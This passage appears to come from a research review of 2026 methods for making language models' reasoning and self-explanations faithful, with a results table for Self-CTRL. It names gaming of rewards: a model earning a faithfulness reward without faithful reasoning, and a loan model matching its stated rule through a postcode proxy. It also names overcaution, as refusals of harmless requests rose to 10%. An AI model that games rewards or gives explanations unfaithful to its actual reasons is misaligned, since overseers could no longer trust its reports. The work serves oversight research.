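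In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that would let a simulator predict the models' answers to altered questions. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method gained 35 percentage points on questions with hints but only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions.

*Why2Speak* (2026) found no measurable gain on any of its unrewarded tests. It rewarded a model based on how much the model's decision changed when the researchers altered its written reasoning, but even that quantity did not improve. The paper suggests that a model can earn this reward by becoming sensitive to whether any reasoning is present, regardless of its content. Repeated runs with the same reward also differed more from one another than runs with different rewards did, so a single successful run would have been weak evidence.

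### Training the explanation, the behaviour or both

The largest gain on an unrewarded test comes from Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*. They ask Llama 3.1 8B to state a rule for a category of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination. In a separate context, the model responds to one of those requests. A jury, made up of the same model prompted to take different ethical positions, then scores how well the response fits the rule. With φ for this score, training moves the weights in the direction

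average of [∇log p(response) + ∇log p(rule)] · φ,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Using only the first term trains the behaviour, and using only the second trains the explanation. Because both depend on the same weights, a penalty limits the drift in whichever one the researchers want to keep.

They first tried the method on biased coins, where the correct explanation is a number. The model had learned to imitate sequences of flips from named coins, but for many coins it had not been given the probability of heads. Before training on consistency, its stated probabilities for these coins were less accurate than always guessing the average (an R² of −0.23, where 1 is perfect). Afterwards, R² was 0.65 for these coins and 0.64 for coins left out of this training.

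Pres and colleagues tested the rules about requests in two ways that were not part of the reward. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted which of 400 new requests the model would refuse, with and without seeing the rule. In the other, Gemini wrote requests that the model would refuse if the rule was accurate, and the researchers counted how many the model refused.

| What the reward trains | NSG on new requests | Expected refusals that occurred |
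|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | −0.09 | 36% |
| Explanation | 0.81 | 92% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 62% |

This is strong evidence that the rules became more informative, although both tests, like the reward, measure whether a rule fits a response. In early attempts, the model often said only that it tried to "be safe", which fits almost any response. To get this result, the researchers had to ask for specific conditions and include both refused and accepted requests in the training data.

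### Is it a fault to change the behaviour?

A model's behaviour can also change to match its explanations. Li and colleagues suggest doing this deliberately, since a false self-description may still accurately describe how the model should behave. If a model claims to refuse requests for discriminatory essays and then writes one, most developers would rather correct the behaviour than the claim. When Pres and colleagues trained a model's behaviour to match its self-descriptions, the success rate of attacks on a standard safety test fell from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%.

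NSG nevertheless fell to −0.29. Pres and colleagues say this happened because behaviour training mainly changes the responses and does little to improve the rules. But a low NSG doesn't always mean a model is hard to predict. Suppose a predictor is right 60% of the time before the model is trained, with or without the explanation. After training, it is right 90% of the time without the explanation and 87% with it. NSG is now −0.3, although the predictor is far more accurate than before. A developer who wants a predictable model should therefore look at both accuracies, not just NSG.

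Whether the change is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. An auditor who wants to understand a model already in use gains nothing from a description that fits only a retrained version. For a developer still training the model, a rule that becomes true during training is as useful as one that was true from the start, provided it also holds for inputs outside the training data. Pres and colleagues did not test whether such rules hold for deliberately adversarial inputs. They warn that this kind of training may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

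Developers need to know whether training changed the model's explanations or its behaviour. Guo and colleagues checked this by training a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B to explain the trained model. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, the same as the trained model's score when explaining the original model, so the behaviour had not become easier to explain. Cheah and colleagues can't rule out a change in behaviour. They recorded which words mattered to the model's decisions before training, and they acknowledge that those decisions may have shifted to fit the records. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether the final scores use the original model's decisions or the trained model's.

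A model's decisions can match its explanation even if it makes them for a different reason. Suppose the bank's loan model is trained to make decisions that fit its stated rule of refusing applicants with three missed payments. If nearly all such applicants live in a few postcodes, the model could get the reward by refusing applicants from those postcodes instead. Someone who used the stated rule to predict its decisions would still be right about nearly every ordinary application. To detect the difference, an inspector would have to test applications from people in those postcodes who have no missed payments.
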